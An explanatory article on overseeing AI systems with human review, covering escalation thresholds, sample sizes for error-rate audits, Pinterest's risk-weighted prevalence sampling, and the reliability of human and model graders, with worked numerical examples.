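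The published figures imply that the predictor caught about 100 of the 150 mistakes and the simple rule about 103. Counting each mistake once, the predictor cost about $123 and the simple rule about $219. The predictor is still clearly better than the simple rule, since it caught almost as many mistakes with fewer than half the reviews. But it cost only slightly less than never escalating, which cost $127. On the videos, the predictor cost more than never escalating for two of the nine models, even in the published figures. With the double counting removed, it doesn't clearly save money for any of them.

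The return is poor mainly because reviews are expensive relative to mistakes. When a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated decisions are wrong. If a review cost $0.50 and a mistake cost $20, the same decisions on the texts would cost about $1,100 under either method, compared with $3,000 for never escalating. Nearly all of the $1,100 would come from the roughly 50 mistakes that each method missed, so a supervisor would want to escalate far more. Bachar and colleagues tested only cases where a review cost between 40% and 90% as much as a mistake.

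Disagreement between models can also be a sign that a person should review an output. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes a method that compares several models' reasons as well as their verdicts. Two models might both remove a photo, one because it mocks the man in it and the other because it shows him without his consent, and a simple vote would count this as agreement. The method was better at finding posts that divided human annotators than measures based only on verdicts or on the amount of disagreement, but the researchers have not yet tested whether it helps reviewers at work.

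### Asking a second model before asking a person

A system can also gather more evidence before it escalates a case. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a post breaks a rule. The system queries one model, updates its estimate, and keeps querying until the chance of error falls below a set limit.

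Suppose each model is right 90% of the time and the system starts with even odds that a post is a violation. One answer of "violation" raises the odds to 9 to 1, a second to 81 to 1, and a third to 729 to 1. If the supervisor tolerates a 1% chance of error, the system can stop once one answer is three votes ahead. It therefore makes only three queries for easy posts and more for posts on which the models disagree.

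Li and colleagues' rule uses at most two models, however many are available. One is the most efficient at confirming violations and the other at confirming that posts are harmless, given their price, speed and how informative their answers are. The system uses the first when a post currently looks like a violation and the second when it looks harmless. As the tolerated error rate approaches zero, the rule's cost approaches the lowest possible. At ordinary error rates, the best rule may need every available model.

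The guarantee assumes that the supervisor knows each model's accuracy, and that each model is right more than half the time on both kinds of post. It also assumes that, given the truth about a post, each answer is independent of the others. Real models are unlikely to meet the last condition. A caption that misleads a model once will probably mislead it again, and may mislead a different model too. If the answers always matched, three votes of "violation" would still leave a 10% chance of error, rather than the calculated 0.14%. On the medical questions, 20 matching answers were sometimes wrong, which would almost never have happened if the models' mistakes had been independent.

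Li and colleagues measured how accurately 18 models judged 1,084 proposed solutions to university mathematics problems, then simulated answers at those rates. The simulated answers were independent by design, so the experiment doesn't test independence. At strict error limits, the rule usually cost only a few per cent more than their benchmark. This is good evidence about cost, but it doesn't show that the error rate would stay within the limit on real posts. A platform could check that by running the rule on posts that experts have already labelled. It should also limit the number of queries and escalate any post that remains unsettled.

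### Mistakes made with confidence

The main objection to escalating by estimated error is that reviewers never see the mistakes in cases the system rates as low-risk. In the support example, the chatbot estimated a 0.5% risk of error for 8,800 cases a day. If the true rate were 3%, those cases would contain 264 mistakes rather than 44. The reviewers would catch the 82 mistakes in their queue and have no sign that another 264 were getting past them.

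Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model recognize when it might be wrong. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested models in a simulated shop where a second customer matched the same search as the customer making the request, but the lookup tool returned only one of them. Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol, changed the wrong person's account because nothing in their input indicated that a second customer existed. A fixed check that refused any change while more than one customer matched could have prevented the error. Meta's support assistant likewise needed a working identity check more than a better estimate of its own uncertainty.

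A system that learns from reviewers can make this blind spot permanent, because it gets no feedback on the cases it handles alone. Saketos and colleagues found that a version of their system that relied on simple averages could overestimate the model's reliability after a few good results. It then stopped escalating similar cases, so the error was never corrected. Their solution is to assume the model is unreliable at each level of confidence until enough reviews show otherwise. This guards against early luck, but the system may stop sending cases to reviewers once that threshold is met. Their analysis also assumes that accuracy never changes, whereas a shop's chatbot can become less accurate as soon as someone edits the returns policy.

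Lykouris and Weng's system sends reviewers some posts mainly to learn from the labels they give. To protect reviewers' time, it keeps at most one such post in the queue at once. But because the system picks posts whose labels seem most useful for later decisions, these posts don't show how often it errs overall.

The supervisor therefore also needs to have a random sample of unflagged cases checked for as long as the system runs. Reviewers can grade these cases after the customer has received the reply, so they don't have to be held. If reviewers find errors in 3% of cases for which the chatbot's estimated error rate was 0.5%, the supervisor can correct the estimates and look for what the errors have in common.

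Checking a random draw of decisions still misses some mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of fraud detection, where nobody learns whether a declined purchase was legitimate. An ad platform that bans a suspected scammer has the same problem. Random checks also usually find mistakes too late to help the person affected. If the system wrongly deletes an account on Monday and a reviewer finds the mistake on Thursday, the user's photos may already be gone. The system's confidence therefore shouldn't exempt an irreversible action from a hold.

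### Moving the threshold to fit the staff

When the queue grows too long, the quickest fix is to raise the cut-off until reviewers can keep up. This is reasonable in an emergency, since it has the same effect as reviewing the riskiest cases first. But it can easily become permanent, because the queue looks manageable, the escalation rate has fallen, and the extra mistakes don't appear in any report, since nobody reviewed those cases. The cut-off may look technical but reflect a decision about money, like Meta's 95% threshold for banning suspected scammers.

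The supervisor can make that decision visible by recording both the cut-off that the costs justify and the one in use. When volume doubled in the support example, 1,200 cases a day fell between the two. Reviewing those cases would have cost $600 a day, while the 48 mistakes in them cost $960. A manager can use those figures to decide whether to hire five more reviewers.

Reviewers who are asked to work faster may catch fewer mistakes, even if they see every case. At one minute per case, the five reviewers could get through all 2,400 cases, which contain 164 mistakes. If they instead reviewed only the riskiest 1,200 at their normal pace and missed nothing, they would catch 116. To match that at the faster pace, they would have to catch at least 71% of the mistakes, in a queue where about 93% of the cases are fine.

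The company can also reduce the number of cases, for instance by taking the chatbot off a subject it handles badly or by generating fewer ad variations. It also has to decide what happens to a case when no reviewer is free. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system acts alone whenever the queue is full. That is acceptable for a question about a delivery, but a $1,200 refund should wait, and an ad with an unchecked health claim should stay unpublished. Moderation is harder because the platform has to either leave a post up or take it down while the post waits for review.

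## How many outputs must reviewers read?

The number of outputs reviewers must read depends mostly on how rare the errors are and how precisely the supervisor needs to know their rate, and hardly at all on how many outputs the system produces. Reviewers can estimate the rate of a common kind of error from a few thousand outputs, whether the system produces a million a month or a billion. But those few thousand may not include any examples of a rare and serious failure.

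### A simple random sample

Suppose a platform removes a million posts in a month. An auditor selects 2,000 of them in a way that gives every removal the same chance, and finds that 48 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 48/2,000, or 2.4%. A different 2,000 posts would probably have contained a few more errors or a few fewer, and the margin of error allows for that luck:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

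Here *p* is the estimated rate and *n* is the number of posts in the sample. The margin is 0.67 percentage points, so the auditor can report an error rate between about 1.7% and 3.1%, or 17,000 to 31,000 wrongful removals. Statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval because the method produces a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time.

The total number of removals doesn't appear in the formula. If 2.4% of removals are wrong, each post the auditor draws has a 2.4% chance of being a mistake, whether there are a million removals or a billion. The total matters only when the sample is a sizeable share of it, because fewer posts are then left unread. If the platform had removed only 10,000 posts, the margin would be 0.60 points instead of 0.67. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025), a study of language models that screen research literature, needed a sample of 368 from 8,482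 sources for a margin of 5 points, and would have needed 385 from a billion.

The size of the sample matters much more, though with diminishing returns, since the auditor has to read four times as many posts to halve the margin of error. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, a study of how to check the labels in training data, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate that with an error rate of 5%, the margin is about 4 percentage points for a sample of 100 and 2.75 for a sample of 200. They note that people who check labels usually give no reason for their sample size and often choose one that is too small.

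Detecting a change in the error rate between two months takes more reading than estimating the rate for one month. Suppose the auditor reads another 2,000 removals the next month and finds 60 errors, or 3.0%. The rate seems to have risen by 0.6 percentage points, but the margin of error on the difference is about 1 point, so chance could easily explain the rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the auditor would have to read about 11,500 removals in each month.

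When errors are rare, the number of errors the auditor finds is a better guide to precision than the number of posts in the sample. The 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimated error rate, is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of errors found. With 48 errors, the margin is 28% of the estimate. Reducing it to 10% takes about 380 errors, so the auditor would have to read nearly 16,000 posts at an error rate of 2.4%, or about 380,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

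### When reviewers find no errors

If reviewers find no errors, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the sample had proved that the system never makes errors. Klie and colleagues advise against using this formula for low error rates and recommend exact methods. Reviewers who find no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases can also use a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

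If reviewers check *n* random cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because, at an error rate of *p*, the chance that all *n* cases are correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Reviewers therefore need 300 random replies, all correct, to conclude that the error rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 to conclude that it is below about 0.1%. If they find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/*n*.

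Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same check applies when people review chatbot conversations, because a transcript alone can't show whether a refund arrived.

A small sample with no errors can look more reassuring than it is. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked information that a language model had extracted from clinical trial documents. They agreed with 35 of the 40 items the model was least confident about, and with all 24 items chosen at random from the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that their labels were about as accurate as fully manual ones. But finding no errors in 24 items suggests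 only that the error rate is below about 12%. The rate among the low-confidence items was 12.5%, so the other items could have been wrong almost as often.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes a supervisor only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough, which usually takes less reading than estimating its error rate. Making that decision from a sample is called acceptance sampling. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the online handbook of the US standards agency NIST, the American military first used it on bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

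The shoe shop could use the same method on its 80,000 ad variations. An employee reads 300 at random and releases the batch if no more than five are bad. The batch has a 92% chance of passing if 1% of its ads are bad, a 44% chance if 2% are bad, and an 11% chance if 3% are bad. A batch that passes with 1% bad ads still puts 800 bad ads in front of customers.

Inspectors can save time by stopping as soon as the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a collection of labelled news text in which 6.4% of the sentences contained a mistake. Their strict plan was meant to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. An inspector who reconsidered the verdict after each sentence could stop after 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a sample of fixed size and at least 803 for estimating the error rate to within one percentage point. The saving was smaller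 for a collection of film reviews whose 2% error rate lay between the two limits, where the average was 462 rather than 682.

A rejected batch of bullets stays in the warehouse, and the shoe shop can likewise hold back its ads. But by the time reviewers check a batch from a moderation system or a chatbot, the platform has already removed the posts and customers have already received the replies. For those systems, rejecting a batch can only mean rechecking the rest of it or halting the system.

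Factory standards also assume stable production. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) calls for each batch to contain one type of product, made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process.

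A random sample still gives a fair estimate of a mixed batch's average error rate, but one group's rate can be much higher than the average. Suppose the 80,000 ads are divided equally among ten languages and all the bad ones are in Polish. If 1% of all the ads are bad, then 10% of the Polish ads are bad, and the batch still has a 92% chance of passing.

Stability matters even more when inspectors use past results to decide how much to inspect next. Under the Department of Defense's rules, they can switch to smaller samples after ten accepted batches in a row if production is steady and the samples contained few enough defects. They switch to stricter inspection when two of five consecutive batches fail. The 2026 ISO edition also lets them skip some batches when quality has been consistently good.

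A supervisor applying these rules to an AI system should treat each model update or policy edit as a new production process and return to normal inspection. Even then, the supervisor will miss some changes, because scammers can invent a new trick and customers can start asking about a new product while the system stays the same.

### Looking for rare failures

The Department of Defense warns that its sampling tables don't suit products with only a few defects per million. Many of the failures supervisors worry about most are also rare, and random sampling is a poor way to find them.

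Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month and makes a serious mistake in 50 of them, such as giving a stranger access to a customer's account. Reviewers read a random 2%, or 2,000 conversations, which takes 167 hours at five minutes each. On average they find one of the 50 mistakes. But each mistake has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that they find none.

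If the reviewers find no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.15%, which still allows up to 150 failures in the month. If they find one, the 95% interval for the month's total is 1 to about 280 failures. They can investigate the cause of that failure, but they have learned little about how common such failures are, and 49 other customers still need help.

The reviewers would have to read about 5,800 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. Reading 2,000 a month for three months gives them about the same chance, but by then 150 customers have suffered the failure.

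Facebook could not label enough posts to measure rare violations reliably by simple random sampling. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company could collect about 1,000 new labels a day for each policy, while some violations occurred in only 1 in 100,000 posts. A simple random sample of 30,000 posts, about a month of labels, would contain no such violations roughly three-quarters of the time. Collecting labels over a longer period would have hidden changes in the rate.

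Torabi and colleagues used classifier scores to get more information from the labels. They divided posts into bands by score, estimated the violation rate in each band, and weighted each rate by the band's share of all posts. They started by assuming that any band might contain violations, so they didn't estimate a band's rate as zero just because reviewers found no violations in it.

For the rarest violations, Facebook gave regulators the upper end of the estimated range instead of the middle. This is cautious, but the upper end can fall because the company has labelled more posts, even if nothing on the platform has changed.

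### Reading some groups more than others

Reviewers can use stratified sampling to read more outputs where errors are likely. They divide the stream into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. They then weight each group's error rate by its share of the stream.

Suppose 5% of a busy chatbot's conversations are about refunds, and 10% of those contain a mistake, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or just under 1%. The table compares three ways to choose 2,000 conversations for review.

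| Design | Refund conversations read | Others read | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for the refund rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 100 | About 1,900 | ±0.43 points | ±5.9 points |
| Half from each group | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.43 points | ±1.9 points |
| Best split for the overall rate | 370 | 1,630 | ±0.36 points | ±3.1 points |

Reading equal numbers from each group makes the refund estimate three times as precise but hardly helps with the overall rate, because reviewers then read fewer of the other 95% of conversations. Before drawing the sample, the supervisor has to decide which estimate matters more.

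Without weighting, reviewers would overstate the error rate. If they read 1,000 refund conversations and 1,000 others, they would find about 100 mistakes in the refund conversations and 5 in the others, and report an error rate of 105/2,000, or 5.3%, more than five times the true figure. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of what developers of code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing, sampled some kinds of document more heavily than others. To correct for this, it weighted each of the 230 items that people checked by the inverse of its group's sampling rate.

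An AI grader that scores every output can also reduce the number people have to read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a method in which the grader scores everything, people score a random subset, and the average difference between their scores on that subset is used to correct the grader's overall average. If the grader marks 3% of all replies as wrong, but its rate on the subset is 0.8 percentage points higher than the human reviewers' rate, the corrected estimate is 2.2%. A biased grader therefore doesn't bias the result, although a poor one saves reviewers little work.

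How much human scoring an AI grader saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human scores that the grader can predict. Suppose R² is 0.7 and a supervisor wants an estimate as precise as 200 human scores would give. By Kim's formula, people need to score only 65 outputs if the grader scores 2,000. However many more the grader scores, people must still score at least 60.

For rare errors, R² can be low even when the grader seems excellent. If 1% of replies are wrong, a grader that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags only 1% of correct replies has an R² of about 0.42, so it can reduce the reading by at most 42%. Reviewers can cut their reading much further by sampling flagged and unflagged replies separately and reading a larger share of the flagged ones. With the best split between the two groups, they would in theory need about a sixth as many replies as in a simple random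 sample.

Kim also considers having people score more of the outputs that the grader scores less reliably. In her example, the grader's R² is 0.8 on half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 on the other half. The best split between the halves needs 94 human scores, and a poor one needs 195. Sampling both halves at the same rate needs about 101, so the best split saves only about seven.

### How Pinterest samples its views

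Pinterest, where users share images and videos called Pins, uses a risk score to choose which Pins to sample, without dividing them into groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year. For each rule, it estimates the share of the day's views that went to Pins violating that rule.

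The system starts with every Pin that received at least one view that day. It gives each Pin a weight, normally its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. If a Pin has no score yet, the system fills in a typical value, such as that day's median. It also adds a tiny amount to every score, so that no Pin has a zero chance of selection. The general formula is:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

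Pinterest normally sets both exponents, ν and γ, to 1. Setting γ to 0 makes the system sample by views alone, while a higher γ gives more weight to Pins with high risk scores.

To draw the sample, the system generates a random number between 0 and 1 for each Pin, divides the number's negative logarithm by the Pin's weight, and keeps the Pins with the smallest results. Pins with higher weights are more likely to be selected, but those with lower weights can be too. The system needs only one pass through the day's Pins and doesn't have to keep them all in memory. It typically selects between 10,000 and 100,000 Pins a day for each policy. A language model then labels them, and Pinterest monitors the model's mistakes separately.

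An invented platform with only five Pins shows how the estimate works. The example ignores the tiny addition to the scores.

| Pin | Views | Risk score | Breaks the rule | Weight | Chance per draw | Views ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.10 | No | 500 | 25% | 20,000 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.10 | No | 300 | 15% | 20,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.80 | Yes | 800 | 40% | 2,500 |
| D | 600 | 0.50 | No | 300 | 15% | 4,000 |
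| E | 400 | 0.25 | Yes | 100 | 5% | 8,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | 2,000 | 100% | |

Pins C and E break the rule and together have 1,400 of the 10,000 views, so the true prevalence is 14%. If the system sampled by views alone, 14% of its draws would be violations, but adding the risk score raises that share to 45%.

Suppose the system draws 20 Pins, with repeats allowed, and gets exactly the expected mix: A five times, B three times, C eight times, D three times and E once. Nine of the 20 draws are violations, but reporting 45% would greatly overstate the prevalence. The system therefore counts each draw as the Pin's views divided by its chance of selection, shown in the last column. The violations add up to 8 × 2,500 + 8,000 = 28,000 and all 20 draws add up to 200,000, so the estimate is 14%, which matches the true prevalence.

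The correction works because the more likely the system is to pick a Pin, the less each draw of that Pin counts. Views affect both the chance of selection and the size of the count, so they cancel out, and each draw counts in inverse proportion to the Pin's risk score. A draw of Pin A, with a score of 0.10, counts eight times as much as a draw of Pin C, with a score of 0.80.

Real samples rarely match the expected mix. The estimate would be 16.3% if the system drew E twice and C seven times, but 11.6% if it drew C nine times and never drew E. Violations with low risk scores cause much of the uncertainty because the system seldom draws them and each one has a large weight in the estimate.

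Pinterest can also use the same sample to estimate prevalence in a particular country or part of the site, because it stores where each sampled Pin's views came from. But a country with 1% of the views will usually contribute few violations, so its estimate will be much less precise than the overall one.

### What Pinterest gains from the risk score

Over a year of daily runs, Pinterest's samples contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone would find with the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence of violations confidential and doesn't say how much narrower its confidence intervals became.

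The researchers estimated the gain in precision by simulating 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, and drawing samples of 10,000. Sampling on the risk score as well as views raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Pinterest would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get the same precision by sampling on views alone. The simulated score raised the share of violations by less than the real scores did, so the actual gain may be larger.

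The estimate can be right on average even if the risk score is inaccurate. When the simulated score became worse at separating violations from harmless items, the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence. The interval became 27% wider with a moderately worse score and 63% wider with a much worse one. A platform can therefore use an imperfect model to choose which items reviewers read, provided it knows every item's chance of selection.

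Relying too heavily on the score can be worse than ignoring it. When the researchers set γ to 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. A few low-score items carried so much weight that the 10,000 labels were worth only about 100 equally weighted ones.

In the five-Pin example, with γ at 4, Pin C has a 91% chance of selection on each draw, while A and B together have less than 0.2%, although they account for 80% of the views. Twenty draws will probably produce about 18 Cs and two Ds, which give an estimated prevalence of 58%. Replacing one C with an A would lower the estimate to 0.4%. The method is still correct over a very large number of draws, but that is little help to a supervisor who has to act on today's figure.

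The researchers recommend using the lowest γ that finds enough violations. They also advise watching the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted items that would give about as much information. This measure can be misleading, though. With γ at 1, it was only 43% of the actual sample, yet the interval was much narrower than with γ at 0 because the extra violations more than made up for the uneven weights.

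### Why flagged cases can't give an error rate

Pinterest can correct for reading risky Pins more often because it knows each Pin's chance of selection, but complaints can't be corrected this way because nobody knows the chance that a particular customer will complain. A company with 500 justified complaints may have made 1,000 mistakes and learned of half of them, or made 10,000 and learned of one in twenty. If it makes the complaint button easier to find, complaints may double while the number of mistakes stays the same.

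Some errors have no chance of appearing among complaints, so weighting the complaints cannot correct for their absence. Pinterest's researchers note that users may not report harmful content they were looking for, and that rare kinds of violation produce too few reports to measure. Drug regulators face the same difficulty because doctors and patients choose which side effects to report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using such reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs, and favours the rule of three when trials found no cases.

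Cases that software picks out have the same weakness. Klie and colleagues accept that programs can find likely mistakes in labelled data, but recommend random sampling to measure the error rate. A program finds the kinds of mistake it can recognise, so the share of errors among its picks depends on the program as well as the data.

Reviewers can still use flagged cases to estimate the overall error rate if they also read a random sample of the rest. In the earlier support example, the chatbot handled 10,000 cases a day, and reviewers found 82 mistakes in the 1,200 cases it flagged. Suppose they also read a random 400 of the other 8,800 and find 12 mistakes, or 3%. That implies about 264 mistakes among the unflagged cases, for a total of about 346 and an error rate of about 3.5%.

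The flagged cases alone would have given a misleading error rate, whether the 82 mistakes were divided by the 1,200 flagged cases (6.8%) or by all 10,000 cases (0.8%). The combined estimate is still rough, since the true number of mistakes could be anywhere from about 200 to 490. At two minutes a case, reviewing the extra 400 takes about 13 hours, a third of the time the five reviewers already spend on flagged cases.

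## Can the people and models that grade the sample be trusted?

Graders' mistakes can bias an error rate estimated from a sample, and the margin of error doesn't account for them. Suppose a chatbot gets 3% of its replies wrong, and a reviewer who checks 1,000 of them misjudges 5% of the good replies and 5% of the bad ones. The reviewer would mark about 77 replies as wrong and report an error rate of 7.7%, although nearly two-thirds of those 77 replies were fine. Checking another 10,000 replies the same way would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would stay near 7.7%.

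### When reviewers disagree

Supervisors can look for such mistakes by having two reviewers grade the same posts without seeing each other's answers. The share of posts on which they agree can mislead when violations are uncommon, because two people who nearly always answer "no violation" will agree most of the time by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

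Suppose two reviewers each mark 10% of posts as violations and agree on 90% of all posts. If they had marked their 10% at random, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The score is low because the reviewers agreed on only a third of the posts that at least one of them had marked.

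*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company uses kappa to test its policies as well as its reviewers. A low kappa suggests that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed. A high kappa shows that reviewers are consistent, but they may all have learned the same wrong reading of a rule, so Pinterest also compares their answers with those of policy specialists.

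A company can also ask three reviewers and take the majority answer. In Pinterest's test on adult content, the majority caught 4.0 percentage points more violations than a single reviewer and wrongly flagged 2.8 points fewer harmless posts, a modest gain for three times the work. Pinterest publishes only these differences, but suppose a single reviewer catches 80% of violations. If three such reviewers made mistakes independently, the majority would catch about 90%. With the reported gain, the majority would catch only 84%, which suggests that reviewers tend to miss the same posts.

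### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers may also go along with a system's verdict when they can see it, as the radiologists did with wrong suggestions about mammograms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 rely on human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

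People follow bad advice from automated systems, a tendency called automation bias. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also reject good advice from these systems. For example, judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

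Green thinks part of the problem is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. This makes a flawed system look safe and gives the agency someone to blame when it fails. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that their form of oversight works.

Green also cites some contrary evidence, an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His critique concerns people who judge a decision as an algorithm makes it, so it applies most directly to a moderator who receives a flagged post with a model's recommendation attached. Someone who grades a sample afterwards doesn't need to know what the system decided.

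### Missing what is rare

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* and ran a similar experiment in 2007. Their 20 participants looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when 2% did.

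The other participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rare tools. Many had apparently seen the tool but pressed "no" out of habit. An undo button would therefore be an easy way to prevent many misses in fast, simple reviews. But the participants took less than three seconds per display on average, and in later experiments, letting people correct their answers didn't help with harder searches.

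Experts working more slowly also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought all the cases were real patients.

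People may miss rarer targets even more often. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Many violations on social media are rarer than that.

If reviewers miss 30% of the violations in a random sample and wrongly flag nothing, the estimated prevalence will be 30% too low. The exact figures may not carry over from searching images to reading chats for false promises. Sampling risky posts more heavily, as Pinterest does, could reduce the problem because reviewers would see violations more often. But a change in the sampling could then alter how many violations reviewers miss, and so move the estimate when nothing on the platform has changed.

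### What helps reviewers

Planting known violations among the real cases makes violations less rare. Airports in many countries already do this. Software projects an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a traveller's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who were looking for a letter T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T, both with and without an additional 50 displays that gave feedback. With the additional displays, the students found more of the Ts in the 250 and raised hardly any more false alarms.

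The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye tracking suggested that these displays drew students' attention to items resembling the planted letter, rather than making them inspect more items. A platform that planted only nude photos might therefore do little to help its reviewers spot drug sales, and would have to plant examples of each kind of violation it wanted them to find.

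Planted cases also measure how much each reviewer misses, if the cases are about as hard as real ones. The supervisor must leave them out when calculating the system's own error rate.

Blind double review is the main alternative. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third settles any disagreement but never sees a cancer that both have missed. If each reader missed 30% of cancers independently, both would miss only 9%. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other usually missed it too. Becker and colleagues report that other experiments have found that a second reader does help with rare targets.

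Chen and Howe compared double review with a single reader who also received planted cases. They ran two experiments with simple artificial images and about 14 first-stage readers in each. Targets appeared in 4% of the images under double review, and the planted cases raised that to 44%. Readers with planted cases tended to find more targets but also raised more false alarms, so there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe didn't recommend a clinical trial. For a platform, more false alarms may be acceptable, since flagged posts are few and a specialist can recheck them.

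Hiding the model's verdict is easier to justify in sample review than when moderators have a queue to clear. Green considers it promising to make people record a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion, and cites experiments in which this improved their decisions. That extra step slows moderators down, whereas sample reviewers don't need to see the suggestion at all. But a reviewer who receives only removed posts can guess that the system judged them all violations. The supervisor can prevent this by mixing in posts that the system left up.

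Slowing people down has a poor record. Becker and colleagues list failed attempts, including a forced delay before answering and live warnings about parts of the image the searcher hadn't looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

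Breaks don't seem to be enough either. Fleck and Mitroff's program prompted participants to rest after every 200 displays, and those who couldn't correct their answers still missed nearly a third of the rare tools. Rotating reviewers through a queue where violations are common might act like a burst of frequent targets, but Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen cases, so changing queues once a week would help little. Limits on working hours may still be worthwhile for reviewers' health, particularly when they look at violent or sexual material.

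### Gold sets and written rubrics

A model doesn't get tired, and it costs much less than human graders. Pinterest used to measure prevalence by taking the majority answer of three people. Tian and colleagues report that replacing them with a language model cut the cost by a factor of more than 30 and the time by a factor of ten. The company then needed a way to tell whether the model's answers were right.

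Pinterest checks its graders against a gold set of posts labelled by the specialists who also settle difficult cases. Because the specialists' time is scarce, software chooses what they label next. It uses a post's image to predict how likely the post is to be in the gold set already, and favours the least likely ones. Pinterest also sorts images into 256 visual groups and checks how many of the groups the set covers. When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the set so that the policy's writers can see which posts the new wording affects before anyone enforces it.

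A gold set built this way has a very different mix of posts from the platform, so some scores on it don't apply to the platform. Suppose a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. About 95% of the posts it flags will be real violations on a gold set that is half violations, but only about 15% will be on a stream where 1% of posts are violations. The 90% and 5% rates may also be different on the platform, since the gold set deliberately contains many hard cases.

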